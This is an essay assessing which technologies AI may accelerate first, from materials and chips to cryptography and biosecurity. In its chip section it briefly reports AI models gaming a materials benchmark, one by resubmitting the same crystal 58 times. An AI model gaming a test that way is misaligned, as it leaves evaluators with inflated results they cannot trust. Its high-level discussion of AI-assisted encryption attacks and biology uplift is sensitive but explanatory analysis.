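Claims about AI and materials often mix up compounds that a computer has predicted, compounds that somebody has made, and compounds that are useful.

Google DeepMind's GNoME system greatly increased the number of predicted compounds. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues used it to find 2.2 million candidate crystal structures (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023). According to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), about 380,000 of them are theoretically stable, meaning roughly that their atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds.

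Theoretical stability is an imperfect guide to what a laboratory can make. The calculations usually assume a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In real crystals, some atoms swap places, and this disorder can determine whether a material forms at all. A material can also last without being the most stable form. Diamond is less stable than graphite under everyday conditions, but it turns into graphite too slowly to notice.

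Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined GNoME's results and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's published structures with experimental records since 1980. About 77% had a familiar ratio of atoms, but only 3.6% used a set of elements that appears together in any of those records. So GNoME mostly combines unfamiliar sets of elements in familiar ratios, and chemists have little experience to draw on when trying to make the resulting compounds. But the 5,000 structures are a curated selection, and the full set may be less unusual.

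Better selection of candidate materials helps labs succeed in making them. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, built a model that estimates whether a lab could make a compound, then used it to search GNoME and two other databases. In three days, they tried to make 16 targets and succeeded with seven.

Published recipes are hard to transfer because they often depend on one laboratory's equipment and habits. Haozhe Wang of Duke University told the Chinese science reporter 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that to get around this problem his team gave AI both the literature and the details of their own furnace. Using the settings it suggested, they grew a semiconductor a few atoms thick on the first try, when students had expected months of trial and error. This is one success, reported by Wang himself.

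Finding a useful material is harder still, as a search for superconductors illustrates. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of chip time and kept 68,000 promising candidates. They made four new superconductors, which work only below 2.5 to 6.5 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The magnet wire in hospital scanners already works at up to about 9 kelvin, and some ceramics work above 77 kelvin, where cheap liquid nitrogen can cool them. The search found real superconductors, but the four new compounds wouldn't make better magnets than existing materials do.

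### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) describes the usual loop. Machines make and measure a sample, and software updates a model of how the settings affect the result. The software then picks the settings that should be most informative to try next.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a film grows properly only above some unknown temperature, and the furnace has 64 settings. Trying every setting takes 64 experiments, but repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes only six. Those six have to be done one after another, though, while a laboratory with 64 furnaces could test every setting at once. Choosing experiments well therefore saves the most time where equipment is scarce.

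In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues let language-model agents run 18 experiments on films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents found that the films grow best between 650 and 690 °C. They deliberately tried some conditions that they predicted would fail, so the experiments produced a testable explanation as well as a good film.

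*Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a chemist rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day, while one automated system can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. But depositing a film is much simpler than running most reactions. The paper also reports that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that bakes powders into solid compounds, produced only a little over two target materials a day.

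A-Lab's results also caused a dispute. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) repeats the original claim that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A-Lab identified its products from their X-ray scattering patterns, and other scientists doubted that the patterns were clear enough to show what it had made. They also questioned whether the compounds were new.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a correction, *Author Correction*. They re-examined the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the software's training data, and explained that "new" had meant new to the software, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected count as 36 of 57. The work was still fast and needed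 few people, but it is much better evidence that machines can make compounds than that they can discover them.

At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would take about 310 years to try to make all of GNoME's 380,000 stable structures. 310 laboratories could do it in a year, so more money could remove much of this bottleneck. Several start-ups, including Lila Sciences, are building AI-driven laboratories. If they succeed, they could shorten materials discovery from decades to a few years or less, according to the journalist David Rotman, cited by MIT News.

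Laboratories would need to become more versatile as well as more numerous. A-Lab's first version couldn't handle compounds that react with air, which include important battery materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer version that handles them inside a sealed chamber.

AI may also make automated laboratories easier to set up. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing ones can run only the procedures that specialists built them for. It describes a system in which AI agents build a digital copy of the laboratory, practise in it, and then write programs for the real equipment. In one test, after a person approved the plan, the agents prepared a 96-well plate to make quantum dots (tiny crystals that emit light), sealed it, and loaded it into a measuring instrument. The crystals then took eight hours to grow, which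 faster planning would not shorten. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how much engineering time the system saves, though that matters most for its effect on other laboratories.

Biologists can use the same loop when they test many samples in the same way. Xu and colleagues describe Eve, a robot that screens chemicals for possible drugs, confirms the promising ones and learns from the results which to try next.

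The loop is much less useful for surgery on a laboratory animal. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work, including neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains. The neuroscientists considered the stakes too high to risk an AI mistake. Liquid-handling robots are also still expensive and inflexible, so most university laboratories handle liquids by hand.

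DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised, and less where research relies on unique observations, fieldwork or large facilities. A laboratory can cheaply replace a failed powder sample, but astronomers can't repeat their observations of an exploding star. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about particle physics, where a test may need a machine that takes years to build.

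AI can speed up part of such work. The Perseverance rover drove itself for about 90% of a 32.1-kilometre stretch on Mars, and its average daily distance rose about tenfold. But as Xu and colleagues note, driving farther doesn't establish anything about the rocks the rover reached.

### Chips

Designing a chip is much like programming. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and computers check that it gives the right answers before anyone makes it. AI can help with both steps. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, the system that found the shorter method for multiplying matrices, had simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. The circuit is a small part of one chip, but every copy Google makes will include the improvement.

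Once a chip is designed, it still has to be manufactured, and each silicon wafer spends months going through hundreds of steps. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and check, and six months to make and test. If AI makes the design and checking six times as fast, the whole project takes nine months instead of 24, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Making more chips also requires more factories, which take years to build, so chip production should speed up later than chip design.

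Another way to improve chips is to stack memory directly on top of the circuits that do the calculations, so that data doesn't have to travel as far. The obstacle is heat, which the insulating layers trap. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test created by the start-up Discovered Materials, evaluated seven AI models on finding insulators that conduct heat well. The models found over 500 candidates with suitable calculated properties, but only one came with a plausible recipe. Many of the other recipes were critically flawed, and some were dangerous to try.

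The models also wasted effort by gaming the test. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same crystal. Even the one candidate with a plausible recipe is still a prediction, and Discovered Materials is trying to make it.

### Energy

Batteries are likely to gain sooner than other energy technologies, because a laboratory can make small ones and test many at once. The slow step is finding out how long a battery lasts, which normally means charging and draining it until it wears out. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that screened 224 ways of charging a battery quickly in 16 days. Software predicted each battery's lifetime from its early behaviour, so researchers didn't have to wait for it to fail. The experimenters estimated in 2020 that testing every option to the end would have taken over 500 days. But a battery with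 a new chemistry may wear out in a way that the software wasn't trained on, so researchers still have to run some full tests.

Power grids gain from faster simulation. Before connecting a new power station, planners calculate whether it could overload the lines. Dario Gil, an undersecretary at the US Department of Energy, has cited AI simulations of the grid that run 1,000 times faster, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. This could shorten the wait for approval, but new lines would still take as long to build.

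AI can help control fusion reactors, which release energy by joining atomic nuclei. One type, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold a gas far hotter than the Sun's centre, and the magnets must be adjusted thousands of times a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI system in a simulator, then used it to control the magnets of a real tokamak. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict and avoid a type of instability in a tokamak in San Diego.

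However, a fusion power station also needs walls that can survive years of radiation, a supply of fuel and a decade or so of construction, and better control doesn't speed up most of this. Another approach to fusion compresses small capsules of fuel. The specialists who make the capsules handle them partly by feel, and Hou and colleagues describe how a moment's inattention can ruin months of their work. AI could help these specialists choose a better capsule design well before it could take over the handling.

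### Robots

AI makes it faster to teach robots. Engineers used to program each movement for a task, but a single model can now turn camera images and an instruction into movements for many tasks. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, though less reliably. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. These results are a better guide to today's robots than the engineering figures from Manso and colleagues, whose papers are older.

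Even a 96% success rate is too low for many jobs. If a robot has to complete 20 steps in a row and each succeeds 96% of the time, it finishes the job only 44% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% success at each step. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again can manage with a lower success rate per step, if its mistakes don't break anything.

The next bottleneck is building the robots. Better software can spread to existing machines in a day, but each new robot needs motors, sensors and hands that survive constant use. Strong motors often need magnets made with rare-earth elements such as neodymium, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that only a few places supply these. If robots became good enough to build factories and more robots, this limit and many of the physical limits on the other technologies would loosen.

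### A ranking

Nobody has measured all these technologies on one scale, so the ranking below is a judgement. It compares how much sooner engineers will have a working, tested result over the next few years, not how soon most people will use it.

| Rank | Technology | Likely early speed-up | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting and design by simulation | Very large for the calculation, smaller for the whole project | AI replaces the slow step itself | High |
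| 2 | Chip design | Large | Computers can check most of the work, but manufacture still takes months | Medium |
| 3 | Robot control | Large | One model can replace much task-by-task programming, but reliability is still too low for many jobs | Medium |
| 4 | Batteries and other materials that laboratories can test in small, standard samples | Moderate | Machines can make and test many samples, and software can shorten some tests | Medium |
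| 5 | Materials with unfamiliar combinations of elements | Very large for prediction, small for useful products | Few candidates come with a workable recipe | Medium |
| 6 | Fusion power stations | Small | Construction and radiation tests take years | High |

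## Could the gains add up to a century of progress in a decade?

AI will probably speed up chip design far more than fusion power, and mathematics far more than either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the gains could still add up to a *century in a decade*, with technology as a whole advancing as far in ten years as it would in a hundred at its recent pace. To show how disruptive this would be, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

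The decade starts when AI contributes as much to research as people do. That hasn't happened yet, but in March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

### How fast research effort grows

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. Research effort by AI could grow at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. At that rate, AI that adds 0.1% to the world's research effort would add 2.5% a year later and over 60% the year after that.

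MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to slow. Their conservative scenario has no software feedback loop and no larger training runs, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. They give the total for the decade as ten million-fold in their table but ten billion-fold in their closing argument. I use ten million here because ten fivefold increases multiply to about 9.8 million.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar order of magnitude in *From AGI to ASI*. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in a decade, even if companies stop increasing their spending on chips. But a million copies of a model may not do the work of a million researchers if the model can't choose good research questions.

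### Why it takes 600 times the effort

Ten times as many researchers don't make technology advance ten times as fast. They duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call *stepping on toes*. Later ideas are also harder to find than earlier ones, which economists call *fishing out*. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both with a standard formula:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

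S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. λ (lambda) is set at 0.75, so 100 times the effort produces only about 32 times the progress. β (beta) is set at 2.4, so when the level of technology doubles, the same effort makes it grow about a fifth as fast. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology's growth settles at 1.25% a year, enough to multiply its level by about 3.5 in a century.

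To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow by 12.5% a year. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, because researchers use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29). Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in all.

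If thinking were all that research needed, a ten million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

### Allowing for physical limits

Research also needs equipment and physical work. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version with physical limits, research effort is a geometric mean of thinking, weighted at 70%, and everything physical, weighted at 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, thinking has to increase almost 10,000-fold. They reach the same figure by multiplying the earlier 1,000 by a safety factor of ten. A ten-million-fold increase is still 1,000 times larger than that.

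The margin depends on using the geometric mean, which has no ceiling. If θ is −1, as in Jones's main case, unlimited thinking can raise research effort only about 11-fold on today's budget, even after all the money has moved to physical work, which is too little for the first jump of 21.5. Reaching 620 would require a research budget about 56 times today's. Research now takes about 3% of the economy, so that budget would exceed today's entire economic output.

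MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would use scarce equipment far better. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing and analysing the most useful experiments. Simulations and old data could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run the rest. All of this would reduce the resources that research needs, but nobody knows by how much.

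Experiments that must be done one after another also limit progress. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a model in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate, because researchers soon run out of work to do in parallel. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase gives growth of 19.6% a year, barely above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up, and this ignores ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

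### Is progress an average, or does the slowest field set the pace?

Their main reply to worries about slow fields is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for them.

Suppose people care about only two technologies, software and batteries, which both normally improve by 1.25% a year. AI makes software improve 19 times as fast but does nothing for batteries. The average of 19 and 1 is 10, so on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption, this counts as a century of progress in a decade. The result is very different if most products need both technologies.

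| How the two technologies combine | Ordinary years of progress in the first decade | In the second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress is the average of the two rates | 100 | 100 |
| The weaker technology counts for more (harmonic mean) | 57 | 17 |
| The weaker technology sets the limit | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, better software helps a great deal at first. After ten years, the software is almost 11 times as good but batteries are only 13% better, so further software improvements add little.

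Jones thinks the real economy has such bottlenecks, on top of those within research. Slow steps hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". For example, someone cured of heart disease may still die of cancer or dementia, so people live much longer only if medicine advances against many diseases.

Fields that advance quickly also tend to count for less in the average. As farming became more productive, food became cheaper, but people didn't eat much more of it. Farming now makes up less than 1% of American output, so doubling its productivity again would barely affect the total. The fields that AI speeds up most could shrink as a share of output in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this effect in a footnote, but it seems to me a serious problem for their argument.

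I therefore doubt that progress in a few fields could raise living standards by a century's worth in a decade. Strategic power is different because it can depend on one technology. A government that gained a century's progress in code-breaking would be much more powerful even if its hospitals hadn't changed.

Much smaller gains would also matter in the long run. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without AI.

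### Robots that build robots

Research would have far more equipment if industry grew explosively, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an *industrial explosion*. At present, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than twice the output, because it doesn't have enough workers to run the new machines. If AI-controlled robots could do nearly all physical work, the workforce could grow along with the machines, because robots would mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots to do the same work.

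*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work with 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year. With construction delays included, doubling would still take well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. This growth doesn't require new inventions, so the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't affect the result.

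The start would be much slower because there are so few robots. Suppose a fully automated sector produces a thousandth of the economy's output and doubles every year. In its first year it adds 0.1% to total output, and it takes ten years to become as large as today's economy. Investors could shorten that time by diverting machine tools and construction workers from other industries, but both are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

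Factories also take time to build. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that construction takes six to nine months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

Binder answers the objection that robots won't be able to do everything. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. This works if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but few of those people could repair chipmaking machines without years of training.

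The estimate also starts from AGI that can control robots as well as a person can. Today's robots are well short of that, so the slow start to industrial growth would come only after they catch up. If AI software can improve itself quickly once AGI exists, superintelligence could arrive before industrial output has doubled. An industrial explosion is therefore unlikely to be an early effect of AI, unless the software feedback loop is weak.

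### Would the value come from research at all?

Erdil and Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expect most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to act independently, handle images and objects, and keep track of a long project. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research. According to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, they also point out that research accounts for only a minor part of past economic growth.

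Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. AI agents did the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments but couldn't carry out a whole research project well. Mathematics is a counterexample, because AI solved famous mathematical problems long before it could do most jobs. So research in some fields can speed up early, even if full automation of research comes no sooner than full automation of office work.

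This argument is about economic value, which is a poor measure of strategic importance. The Manhattan Project, for example, was a small part of the American economy. But if the argument is right, governments should expect AI to disrupt employment and tax revenue before it delivers many new physical technologies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society over decades, not suddenly. In April 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, the car or the internet, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan thinks every stage limits the speed of change, including inventing a method, building products, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity, and self-driving cars took decades because AI had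 to learn from driving.

Binder replies that slow adoption only delays explosive growth, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. But starting to use a chatbot is easier than redesigning a factory or a hospital, so early uptake is weak evidence about the later stages of adoption.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about use than about invention. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 came very fast, but most have changed nothing outside mathematics. A century's worth of inventions could arrive in a decade and then take several more decades to reach most people.

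### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

AI may also draw scientists toward the same topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. A likely reason is that AI tools work best where data is already plentiful.

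The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the higher output, because ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. A 5% narrowing is also small, and most of the papers predate AI agents that can run experiments. But if millions of AI researchers crowded into the same topics, they would duplicate much of each other's work.

In the formula, more duplication means a lower λ. If λ were 0.5, and β were adjusted to match past growth, a century of progress in a decade would take about 2,900 times the effort instead of 620. But λ could also be higher for AI than for people. Some economists think human research shows diminishing returns partly because the ablest people become researchers first. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows. If λ were 1, the requirement would fall to about 290 times the effort. These differences are small compared with a ten-million-fold increase,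 so the physical bottlenecks matter much more to the argument.

### What experts expect

In a survey of AI researchers published in January 2024, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) asked how likely explosive technological progress would be after machines reached human level. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. Respondents were about evenly split on whether progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research. The answers had barely changed since 2016, although AI had improved greatly, so they probably reflect respondents' views of the argument more than new evidence.

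Some individual forecasts have moved more. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil thought it would take about 30 years for AI to do everything people can do remotely. Erdil's more recent median date of 2040 is much sooner, but it still leaves more than a decade in which AI could speed up some fields and not others. Genewein and colleagues don't commit to a date. They think progress could keep accelerating well beyond AGI, or current methods could reach their limits by 2030.

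## Would attack or defence speed up first?

An attacker can use a software flaw on the day somebody finds it, whereas a new drug takes years to reach patients. The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Faster tools can shift this balance toward attack at first and toward defence later, even if both sides get the same tools at the same time.

Suppose a program has 20 security flaws. Its developer and an attacker search it separately with equally good tools, and the developer instantly repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the developer missed.

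| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

With poor tools, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. With better tools, the attacker nearly always finds one that the developer overlooked. With excellent tools, the developer misses almost nothing, so the attacker again rarely finds one. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes this pattern. Nobody knows which of these cases describes today's AI, and the answer surely differs between programs. The least realistic assumption is that developers fix flaws as soon as they find them.

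### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program with one serious flaw. Before AI speeds up the work, the company finds the flaw 200 days after release and attackers find it after 300. The company needs 20 days to write a fix, which hospitals then install at a steady rate over 100 days. AI then makes both sides ten times as fast at finding the flaw, and the company ten times as fast at writing the fix.

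| | Before AI | Finding and fixing 10 times as fast | Installing 10 times as fast too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finds the flaw | Day 200 | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Fix is ready | Day 220 | Day 22 | Day 22 |
| Attackers find the flaw | Day 300 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Hospitals already safe by then | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Last hospital installs the fix | Day 320 | Day 122 | Day 32 |
| Longest exposure | 20 days | 92 days | 2 days |

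The company finds the flaw first in every column, but in the middle column its lead over the attackers shrinks from 100 days to ten, while hospitals still take just as long to install the fix.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. If AI lets them do this in a day, they can attack on day 23, when only 1% of hospitals are safe.

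Real installation times are similar to those in the example. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 8% were still open after a year. Mass attacks typically appeared within five days. These figures predate the AI models that are best at hacking.

Anthropic held back one such model, Mythos, from general release in April 2026 because it could find serious software weaknesses and potentially exploit them. The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Surfaces 2,000 New Vulnerabilities Highlighting Quantum Threat* gives a count of its finds. The count alone is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence, which depends on how many of the flaws are serious and how many people have installed the fixes.

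The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expect advanced AI hacking abilities to become widely available within the year (CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*). They also warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (ExecutiveGov). But they think organisations can use AI to find flaws earlier and respond faster, which reduces the damage (Gizmodo's *Top intel agencies say AI-driven cyber catastrophes are imminent*).

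Defenders gain most in software that nobody has installed yet. If a company that makes hospital software uses its AI to find a flaw before release, hospitals don't have to do anything. New programs could therefore become much safer while older ones become more dangerous.

### What the RSA records mean

Encryption is a harder case, because one mathematical weakness can affect millions of systems at once. In RSA, a widely used method, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the user's messages or forge the user's signature. Longer numbers, meaning those with more bits, are harder to factor.

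From 2020 until September 2026, the longest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using Cognition's Devin agent. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days later with help from Claude. The second effort took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics chip running for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

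Neither record needed new mathematics. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips that both men had sitting idle. The cryptographer Emmanuel Thomé told Scientific American that Lu's feat was "certainly feasible", though not easy. AI's main contribution was to reduce the expert labour needed to set records that had been possible for a while.

Many older devices still rely on 1024-bit keys. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, by the standard formula for the best known method. At the speed of Weis's run, it would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 chips. This estimate ignores the extra memory required and the steps that are hard to divide among chips. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of such chips. Modern systems use keys of at least about 2,000 bits,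 and by the same formula a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to factor as a 1024-bit one.

In November, Google DeepMind found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1024-bit keys. The first forges a signature without factoring the key. Another group had done this in September, using 1,380 core-years (years of work by one processor core) over five months. DeepMind's two agents cut that to 391 core-years and finished in 3.2 days, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). Most of the gain came from better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs.

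This attack works only after the owner's signing service has answered about four billion requests, so an owner who limits requests can probably stop it. DeepMind tested the attack on a software imitation of a signing device rather than a real one.

The second finding is a method for factoring many keys together. Preparation would cost about as much as factoring one key does now, and each key would then add about a thirtieth of that. Factoring 100 keys would therefore cost about as much as factoring four does now. Nobody has built this yet, and the saving is an estimate from a mathematical model. Larger keys remain secure against both methods (Kovacs, 2026, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

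The US standards agency NIST has long ruled out using 1024-bit keys to make new signatures, but it still lets people check old signatures made with them. A machine built 15 years ago may accept any update with a valid signature from such a key. The fix is well known, but somebody has to find each machine and replace its key, and AI doesn't make that ten times as fast.

### Can defenders finish first?

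In the optimistic case, the companies with the best AI find weaknesses first, tell the people who can repair them, and give everyone else time to catch up. This worked for HAWK, a *post-quantum* signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. Post-quantum methods are meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a serious weakness in it.

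*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. The model found a hidden symmetry that cut the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The computing cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the method before anyone depended on it. If AI had found the flaw ten years later, they could not simply have withdrawn HAWK.

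In December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in current encryption. They reported the weaknesses to the government and are keeping their methods secret (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Both say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

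Defenders got the warning first, but installing the replacements will take much longer than the discovery did. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives the most important US government systems until 2030 to replace the encryption that protects their keys and until 2031 to replace their signatures. Agencies have until 2035 to finish everything. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports these deadlines, and also that the NSA suggests longer versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, for systems that can't switch yet.

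Secrecy may not last until 2035. The two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that other groups with similar models could find them too. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy also hinders defenders. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* points out that people who run internet services can't easily work out how exposed they are, because the companies haven't named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common method, is affected (Tsai, 2026, in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

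It is already too late to protect some secrets by upgrading encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, when they can decrypt it. If a spy copied a diplomatic message in 2025, upgrading the sender's system in 2027 doesn't protect that copy. If the message has to stay secret for 20 years, it is at risk even if no attacker can break the encryption until 2035.

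The new methods could also turn out to have weaknesses. In November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three support the standards' security and the fourth describes a better attack for a future quantum computer. The attack is far from practical, but Anthropic said the work lowers its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Organisations would be wise to install systems that let them easily replace the encryption again.

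The pessimistic case relies on slow institutions as well as slow machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A hospital might need a budget, a contractor and a weekend without patients before it can replace an old system. In August 2026, more than 100 technology and financial organisations called on leaders to make cyber defence an immediate priority and to fix known weaknesses in their software (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Their appeal suggests that much of the delay has little to do with finding flaws.

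Whether attack or defence speeds up first seems to depend on the system. Phones and web browsers update themselves, so their makers can install a fix on most of them within days. Defence could gain an advantage on these systems fairly soon. Factory controllers, medical devices and government databases may stay exposed for years. An attacker who only wants money can choose the weakest target, so improving the average system may not reduce attacks much.

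### Biology

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that powerful AI could make people who want to cause destruction, such as terrorists, far more effective. Present AI does this only if it supplies what such people lack, and two controlled studies published in February 2026 give quite different impressions of whether it does.

In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices answered difficult biology questions at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In another study, the research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of real lab tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, but the AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate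 on a typical task by about 1.4, though the data are also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling.

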